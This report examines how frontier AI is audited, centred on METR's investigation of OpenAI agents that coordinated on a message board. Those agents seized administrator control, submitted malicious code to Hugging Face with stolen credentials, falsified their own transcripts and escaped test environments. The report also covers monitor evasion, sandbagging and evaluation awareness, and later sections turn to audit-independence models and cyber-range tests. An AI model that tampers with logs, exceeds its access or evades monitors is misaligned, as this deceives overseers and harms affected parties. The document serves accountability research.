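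Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the first transcripts to mislead. Searching for signs of intrusion is a reasonable way to start, and the company replaced the collection after its own check confirmed the problem. But even though OpenAI was cooperating, it initially supplied less than a third of the evidence. The investigators could ask for more but had no right to it, and an auditor without the full message board to sample from could not have measured the shortfall.

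The falsified transcripts also show that auditors need complete logs that neither the company's staff nor its models can change. The usual advice is to guard against edits by staff, but here the agents under investigation had altered the logs. Agents might also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator control of computers that ran the system. The investigators saw agents try to delete or change messages but never saw one succeed, and they think material changes are unlikely. However, they had no transcripts from the days when changing messages would have been easiest.

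### AI models as audit tools

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). If they averaged three million tokens, one person would need about a hundred working years to read all 1,300. The investigators used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and these agents often directed other agents.

They ran 12 searches over the whole collection, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. The model picked out relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from one to five. Other agents read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, then wrote up what they found. One search looked for agents that tried to warn a human about what was going on. It found none, though between three and six agents briefly considered it.

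The investigators checked passages by hand where they could, but the agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and for several searches the investigators had no time to read much of the output. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewing the case suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

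A more serious worry is that GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, presented it as a paradox that investigating powerful AI may require relying on AI.

This matters more for some findings than for others. If a model reports that an agent falsified a transcript, a person can open the transcript and check. A report that no agent warned a human is much harder to check, because it depends on the model having searched thoroughly and reported honestly. The investigation's most reassuring findings, including that agents rarely tried to deceive people, are of this second type.

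Auditors could reduce the problem without giving up AI tools. They could insert known examples of misconduct into the transcripts and measure how often the model misses them. They could also repeat the important searches with another developer's model. A company unwilling to send confidential transcripts to a competitor could run an openly available model on its own machines. Auditing without AI is not obviously safer. At Redwood, leading models did at least as well as human auditors at spotting sabotaged research, and Wijk and colleagues say that an unaided investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

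OpenAI also controlled the speed of the work. It limited the investigators' use of GPT-5.6 Sol to 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit and 400 million on the third. When its cybersecurity filters interfered with the analysis, OpenAI had to switch them off. A company that wanted to obstruct an audit could leave such limits in place and still say truthfully that it had handed over every file.

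### The dispute over independence

Some critics argue that this investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI set the dates, had a veto over the questions, supplied the evidence and tools, and could redact the result. It can also decline to invite the same investigators after the next incident. The critics prefer the model of an air-crash investigation, in which a public body decides what to examine and publish.

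Wijk and colleagues concede that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these considerations affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission is unusually candid, but pressure of this kind is more likely to produce an omission or a gentler phrase than a false statement, and readers cannot see what was left out. METR refused a fee, but that does not remove the pressure, which came from its need for access.

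METR argues that the exercise sets a precedent because OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way, answered their questions, and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Wijk and colleagues call this "an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation of misalignment incidents". The results give this argument some support. According to early accounts, the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal answers, but the investigators found that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The report also includes facts unflattering to OpenAI. On 4 July, agents' heavy use of an internal system caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations and replaced the system, which erased the agents' earlier messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again.

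The AI commentator Zvi (2026) argues in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the outsiders' report revealed far more than OpenAI's own, which he thought mostly confirmed what was already known. He criticised OpenAI's report for its lack of reflection on decision-making and safety culture. The outsiders could not examine these subjects because the agreement limited them to studying the agents' behaviour.

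On balance, the investigators' analysis and conclusions look independent, but they did not control the scope, the evidence or the final decisions about confidential material. The exercise is good evidence that outsiders can add a great deal when a company cooperates. It doesn't show what they could do at a company that doesn't want to learn the findings or let others learn them, because that company could refuse the investigation or end it after two days.

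### A planned assessment of four developers

METR had already tried a different arrangement, planned in advance and covering several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR could run the models it was judging, which it could not do with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

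METR asked whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. On motive, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a test environment or fabricating results. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

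The evidence on opportunity came partly from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and who disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, the human counterpart of a chain of thought. METR inferred that the models of the time would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. That inference holds only while models need to write out their plans in readable form, and GPT-6 Astra has since proved much better than its predecessor at evading monitors that see only its reasoning. METR expected the risk to grow substantially within months, and about seven weeks after it published, agents at OpenAI set up their message board.

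The companies had less control over publication than OpenAI had in August, but they still had a good deal. They received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. They could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some supporting details were removed without a note. Any company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its information.

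The companies' right to withdraw without readers being told weakens the report more than the redactions do. A company that expects a bad result has the most reason to leave, and if one had left, readers would not know. METR says it offered this option partly because it needed good relationships. For the same reason, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report describes the state of the industry in early 2026, but a regulator could not use it to decide which of the four companies had inadequate monitoring.

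### The four AI Assurance Levels

METR's two exercises differ so much that calling both "independent" gives readers little idea how far to trust either. The AI Assurance Levels, proposed in January 2026 by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), are more precise. AVERI is a non-profit co-founded by Miles Brundage, who previously worked at OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that it aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. Three METR staff members are among the proposal's many co-authors.

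A high level can apply even to an unflattering conclusion. Brundage and colleagues define the levels as follows and call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its chains of thought, and the option to switch off safety filters; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
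| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Partial access to models' internals; samples of logs and training data; computing records; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
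| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware and unannounced visits | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The invented company Harrow shelved the version of a test that went badly for its model Tern. An AAL-1 auditor would run their own tests and read the documents Harrow provided, but would probably never hear of the shelved version. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of Harrow's tests, read some of the logs and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at this level to detect selective reporting of favourable results, but it could still miss the shelved test if Harrow kept every trace of it out of the areas the auditor sampled.

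At AAL-3, the auditor could look anywhere and would also track how Harrow used its computing power. If Harrow did not disclose a large training run, the auditor would see that some computing power was unaccounted for. A hidden test might still go unnoticed, because a test uses far less computing power than training does. Harrow could also interfere with the monitoring. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very skeptical party would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

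At AAL-4, auditors assume that Harrow has both the resources and the motive to cheat, so they need evidence that it would find hard to forge. Cryptographic logs reveal later alterations, and checks built into the hardware confirm what the computers ran. Several audit teams work separately, so corrupting one of them would not be enough. Unannounced inspections leave Harrow little time to hide anything, and rewards for whistleblowers make it risky to involve employees in a cover-up. Other specialists attack the verification system to find its weaknesses before Harrow does. An audit at this level should detect even fairly small hidden training runs and tests.

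Verification this strict comes from arms control, where each side must assume the other might cheat. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need it, and that domestic regulation might too if AI becomes dangerous enough. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Meanwhile, they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

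The scale deals mainly with deception by companies. It introduces cryptographic protection for logs only at the upper two levels, where auditors begin to take seriously the possibility that a company would falsify its records. At OpenAI, agents falsified records without any dishonesty by the company, so an audit at the lowest level may need protected logs too. Even AAL-4 would not by itself solve the problem of evaluation awareness.

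### Grading the two METR exercises

The August investigation rates AAL-1 at most. It took six working days over less than three weeks, which is at the short end for that level. Its access to the model fell below the standard, since even AAL-1 auditors can query the system they examine. It also relied on OpenAI's statements for important facts, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and the replacement of the internal system on 6 July. The free model use alone was worth about as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire AAL-1 audit would cost, which suggests that their figures may be too low for incidents on this scale.

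The investigators tested for themselves whether the transcripts were complete and based their conclusions about the agents mainly on direct evidence, as an AAL-2 auditor would. Their account of what the agents did on the message board therefore deserves more confidence than the investigation's AAL-1 grade implies. The grade does fit any broader conclusion about OpenAI, because the investigators could not choose which period to study, examine the company's decisions or detect deliberate concealment.

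The Frontier Risk Report is a stronger example of AAL-1. METR could run the companies' best internal models and read their chains of thought, its assessment window lasted a month, and it examined how each company used and monitored AI instead of concentrating on one product. A METR researcher also spent weeks testing Anthropic's monitors from the inside, which comes close to AAL-2, but METR had that access at only one of the four companies. To reach AAL-2 overall, METR would have needed to rerun a sample of each company's own evaluations, inspect logs and records of decisions, and confirm that the models it received were the ones in use. Its published summary describes none of these checks. The companies' right to leave silently is also hard to reconcile with any higher grade. An auditor cannot give much assurance about a company that may end the audit, and erase its part in it, once it sees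 what the auditor is likely to conclude.

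## Auditors paid by the companies they audit

METR took no fee for its August investigation at OpenAI but still relied on the company for access. In older industries, companies usually pay their own auditors, and researchers have measured how this affects the auditors' reports. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where an experiment changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, and independent engineers then checked the auditors' readings.

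### False readings in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that are likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind. Some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

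To check the reports, engineers made unannounced visits and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found 59% of the plants above the limit and 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported about 85% of readings as compliant, while the engineers found about 56% compliant.

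### The reform and its effects

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineers back-checked the auditors' work by repeating a random 20% of their readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

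The reform reduced the gap between reported and actual compliance from 29 percentage points to about 5, but some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, while back-checks found 14% in that range.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the experimenters' own research network, reports a 28% reduction. The estimate partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, but they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

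The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because of how the regulator applied penalties. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants risked a serious penalty.

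### Which parts of the reform mattered

Random assignment, pooled payment and back-checks all began together, so the experiment shows that the package worked but not which part of it did. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come from the more honest firms volunteering, or from higher incomes making firms more scrupulous generally.

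The accuracy bonuses started a year later, so there is some separate evidence about them. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This suggests the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but their timing was not random, and something else might have changed at the start of the second year. The separate evidence for back-checks is more tentative. Towards the end of the experiment, audit firms reported more accurately at plants in the old system if one of their clients had recently been back-checked.

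Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an assigned auditor could keep the fee and invent the readings, or sell the plant a favourable report. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, even an assigned auditor would have a reason to skip the work. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that a law copying only one part would work. The old system also suggests that certification and limits on consecutive years achieve little while auditors still need the next contract.

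Gujarat made random assignment compulsory across the state in 2015. Software assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials have a choice, and plants pay a fixed price. India's national rules of 2025 also select auditors at random and bar anyone who previously consulted on the project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the national system also needs pooled fees and repeat audits. Even the full package might weaken with time. Duflo and colleagues measured it for only two years, and they warn that back-checkers could eventually collude with auditors.

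### Financial auditing after Enron

The best-known failure of a client-paid auditor is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. They say that Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design, and that its internal incentives favoured keeping the client happy. A ban on consulting would have solved only the first problem, because Andersen would still have had a $25 million audit fee to lose.

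The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the United States has the equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks but not its random assignment or pooled payment.

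In Gujarat's back-checks, engineers measured the pollution again, whereas PCAOB inspectors check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. A serious deficiency means that the auditor did not. The PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on the audit firm Deloitte that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the client's accounts are materially wrong. An AI regulator that only inspected auditors' files would likewise not check whether the test results were right, and could approve a thorough audit of a test that the model had recognised as a test.

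Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict, because companies that issue debt usually pay for the ratings that investors rely on. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than colleagues who dealt with the business side, so the agency evidently had the expertise to do better. In 2008, New York's attorney general got agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. That may prevent an issuer from withholding payment for a poor rating, but the issuer can still choose another agency for its next product.

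### Did inspections improve financial audits?

The effect of inspections is hard to measure inside the United States because the PCAOB must inspect every firm that audits public companies, which leaves no uninspected group for comparison. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* instead compares auditors abroad, where some governments have barred the PCAOB from inspecting auditors of US-listed companies. The study found that auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began.

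The wider literature is less settled. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* says earlier research generally found little evidence that inspections improve US audits. A later paper, *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, concludes that the evidence now favours inspections on balance. The comparison between countries that admit foreign inspectors and those that refuse them is more persuasive evidence because it has a control group, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

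PCAOB inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so their figures do not show how often client-paid audits are deficient overall. Among the "Big Four" audit firms, the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It dropped to 8% in 2025, as Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5% in a single year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

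CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the firms' better results may reflect more lenient inspections. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. If the earlier trend had continued, the deficiency rate would have been 14% to 17% rather than 8%, and the chance that random variation explains the improvement is about 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB also dated the four firms' reports up to nine weeks apart, after dating them all on the same day the year before. That would be consistent with some firms having got findings removed, though the post admits that this is speculation. The rate was also low in 2020, which makes 8% less surprising. Because the law keeps the inspection process confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the audits improved or the inspectors became more lenient.

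### How AI evaluators depend on developers

AI evaluators get their money mainly from philanthropy and from developers. Brundage and colleagues say that an evaluator's pay should never depend on the result, and that no single client should supply a material share of its revenue. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15%. An evaluator paid equally by five developers would get 20% of its revenue from each, so one that worked only for frontier developers could hardly comply.

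Evaluators can also become dependent on a developer that gives them free computing, even if it pays them no fee. They need to run the developer's model to test it, and few could afford large experiments themselves. The risk is greater when the developer also gives them credits for unrelated research, because they could then lose support for more than one project after a critical report. If the law required developers to supply the computing an audit needs, evaluators would not have to rely on goodwill to get it.

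Evaluators' dependence on future access is harder to remove. Paying them from a central pool would not help if Harrow, the invented developer of the model Tern, could still refuse to let a particular evaluator in. Plants in Gujarat's new system could not dismiss their assigned auditor, but each year about 30% of them still filed no audit, in some cases because they disputed that the rules applied to them.

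Staff also move between developers and evaluators. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that developers often hire away the few people qualified to audit them. An evaluator who hopes to work at Harrow has a reason to judge it leniently, and a former Harrow employee may still own shares in the company. Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, and his colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no shares directly in the companies they audit and that people wait before moving between developers and auditors. They accept that a long wait might exclude too many experts, and suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work under someone else's lead.

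Shared donors could link organisations that look separate. AVERI, the institute behind the AI Assurance Levels, does not carry out audits itself. Kahn reports that its funders include philanthropies, a specialist AI insurer, and current and former employees of frontier AI companies. Staff from two of the funders, the AI Underwriting Company and the non-profit Fathom, also helped write the assurance-level proposal. Nothing suggests that this changed its content, and the employees who donated may just want more accountability, as Brundage says. But if one foundation paid for both an audit and its back-check, neither auditor would be entirely free to displease it. Donors who favoured strict regulation could also push evaluators towards alarming findings.

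An evaluator that also consults for a developer has the problem Andersen had. Suppose Harrow pays an evaluator to design its deception test and a year later hires the same evaluator to audit whether the test is adequate. If the evaluator found the test inadequate, it would be criticizing its own work. Good evaluators suggest improvements, so it wouldn't make sense for a rule to ban all advice, but it could ban evaluators from selling a developer the tests, monitors or procedures they will later audit.

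A pooled fund would solve part of this problem by making each evaluator's income depend less on any one company. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, set it up. But in Gujarat the plants did not run the pool or choose the auditors. If the developers' own forum did both, evaluators would have to please the industry instead of a single company. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves that decision to the developers.

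Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay for audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. That incentive is useful but limited, because insurers have little financial reason to care about damage their policies don't cover. Brundage and colleagues don't endorse any payment model, and in January 2026 they called for progress on alternatives by the end of the year.

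### Competitors as auditors

A rival developer doesn't depend on audit fees, and it has the expertise and computing power for serious tests. In early summer 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. They used simulated scenarios to look for sabotage, self-preservation, excessive flattery and willingness to help with misuse.

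Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither company found a seriously misaligned model. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, but the other three OpenAI models were more willing to cooperate with misuse, to the point of giving detailed instructions for making drugs. The companies published at the same time, and they clearly did not suppress every embarrassing result.

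It was still a limited audit. The models were already public, so the findings could not delay their release. Testing a rival's model also cannot show whether the rival withheld a bad result, and few companies would willingly let a competitor see the internal records that could show this.

The incentives are mixed as well. A company might exaggerate a rival's faults to win customers. But it might go easy on a rival that will test its models in return, and both companies benefit if the public thinks AI is safe. Accounting offers a discouraging precedent, since the profession regulated itself through peer reviews before the PCAOB. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* finds that the PCAOB's reports distinguish good auditors from bad ones, but finds no evidence that the peer reviews did. Cross-testing is therefore more promising as an extra source of tests than as a substitute for an outside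 auditor.

### From factories to AI models

Gujarat's reform relied on an agreed way to measure pollution. Auditors and back-checkers sampled the same pollutants at the same outlets using the same standardised methods, so large, repeated differences between their readings were good evidence of false reporting. Deception testing has no such standard. Evaluators use different scenarios and scoring rules, and Brundage and colleagues find that their results are often hard to compare. Government institutes are working on common methods, and in July 2026 their international network issued guidance on automated evaluations, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The guidance helps evaluators run and score tests, but it does not provide an agreed measure of deception.

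Even auditors running the same test may disagree by chance when deception is rare. Suppose Harrow's auditor reports four falsifications in 1,000 runs and a back-checker finds nine in another 1,000. If Tern's true rate were 0.65%, two honest auditors would differ by at least five about one time in five. Gujarat's regulator could average many readings from each auditor before judging the auditor's accuracy, but an AI evaluator might complete only a few audits a year.

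Accuracy bonuses could do harm. If auditors earned more for matching a back-checker, an auditor who devised a better test and caught more deception than the back-checker would earn less. Bonuses would make more sense for questions with definite answers, such as whether the auditor tested the right version and counted every run. A regulator could also give auditors some models with planted deception, as in the auditing games, without telling them which ones. Bonuses could then reward auditors for finding the planted deception, though skill at finding it may not carry over to deception that arises naturally.

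Random assignment also requires several auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, mostly at a handful of non-profits and government institutes. Apollo had about 15 to 20 staff. If only two evaluators could test Tern properly, a random draw would stop Harrow from choosing the more lenient one, but each would expect to audit Harrow again soon. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, so yearly reassignment could waste effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex audits.

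Back-checks are also less useful if an AI model can recognise a test. Plant operators in Gujarat knew in advance when the auditor would visit, so they could run their filters that day and switch them off afterwards. An unannounced back-check could catch this. But if Tern recognises the test itself, surprise makes no difference, because the auditor and the back-checker would both get the same clean result.

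## Government testing institutes and their capacity

A tax-funded public body doesn't need a fee from the company it audits, and a legislature can give it powers that no private evaluator has. Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests frontier models, but neither institute can force a developer to provide a model.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 as a research organisation inside a ministry. It has no regulatory powers, so it depends on developers to let it test models before release, sometimes with safety filters switched off. Its staff studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute publishes technical papers and summaries on its website, and some of its findings appear in developers' system cards. In October 2026, ministers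 were still struggling to agree how far AI rules should go, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

The institute has no legal powers, but it has some influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute contributes to the work of regulators and that its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. The advisory role gives the institute a direct way to bring its findings to the prime minister, but it might also make the institute reluctant to publish findings that would embarrass the government.

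### CAISI

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration created it from the US AI Safety Institute, a change announced in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. CAISI manages voluntary testing agreements with American developers and evaluates foreign models. Congress has not written these tasks into law, and Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings.

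CAISI has about $15 million this year, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The UK institute has almost six times as much, which implies a budget of just under $90 million, and more than three times the staff, so it has more money per employee for pay and computing. The think tank IFP argues that $15 million is too little for the work the administration has given CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors legislation to give CAISI a statutory basis, says it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But the AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill that would give CAISI a statutory basis, provides only $20 million because a procedural rule stopped its backers from proposing more.

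The difference in resources may help explain a difference in results. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from CAISI. The cards are imperfect evidence, because developers write them and CAISI may report privately to other parts of government.

CAISI has also had much less political protection. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and the Office of Senator Budd responded with a letter of inquiry to two White House officials (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). However, NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released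 on 16 June, so the ban either began after that assessment or did not cover foreign models.

### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

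Developers can decline to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It requires the agencies to consult NIST's director through the Commerce Department but does not mention CAISI. The threshold concerns only cyber capability, so a highly deceptive model that was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell what a developer agreed to by joining.

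The US administration can stop a model. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. But Transformer reports that CAISI played only a peripheral part in these decisions. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline, and its evaluation had little effect on the outcome, which depended on a contest between senior officials and business leaders. So the United States has a technical auditor and the power to block a release, but no law connects the two.

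### The UK institute tests GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report is a good example of what a government tester can do when a developer cooperates. The institute used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model must break into without help. In April, the institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. That range was small and weakly defended, and its designers had planted a route for an attacker to find.

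The institute then built Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, advised on the design. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers modelled likely threats, had the security design reviewed and did not plant a way in, so a model would have to discover an attack that nobody had prepared.

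GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12, and an unrelated fault cut the other run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. Successful runs cost a median of about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

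GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which means, with 95% confidence, that its success rate on this network is at least 78%. This is much firmer evidence than a clean result in a deception test, because a model cannot fake a successful break-in. Failures are harder to interpret. The institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, and a model that was sandbagging would also have failed.

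The institute also disclosed that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The network also had no security staff watching for intruders, and the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform with those safeguards on, as in public use.

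OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI first said that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and its card of 17 November rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical. The institute concluded that its results supported the rating, particularly under the second criterion. Because of the configuration error, the results are better evidence that the models can attack from a foothold than that they can get in from outside. The institute plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version.

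OpenAI had chosen its strictest rating two weeks before the institute published, so the institute did not have to contradict it. If OpenAI had chosen a lower rating, the institute could have published its evidence and advised ministers, but it could not have delayed the release. Within government, the NCSC responded to the report by saying that organisations must now reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

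### The UK institute's work on deception

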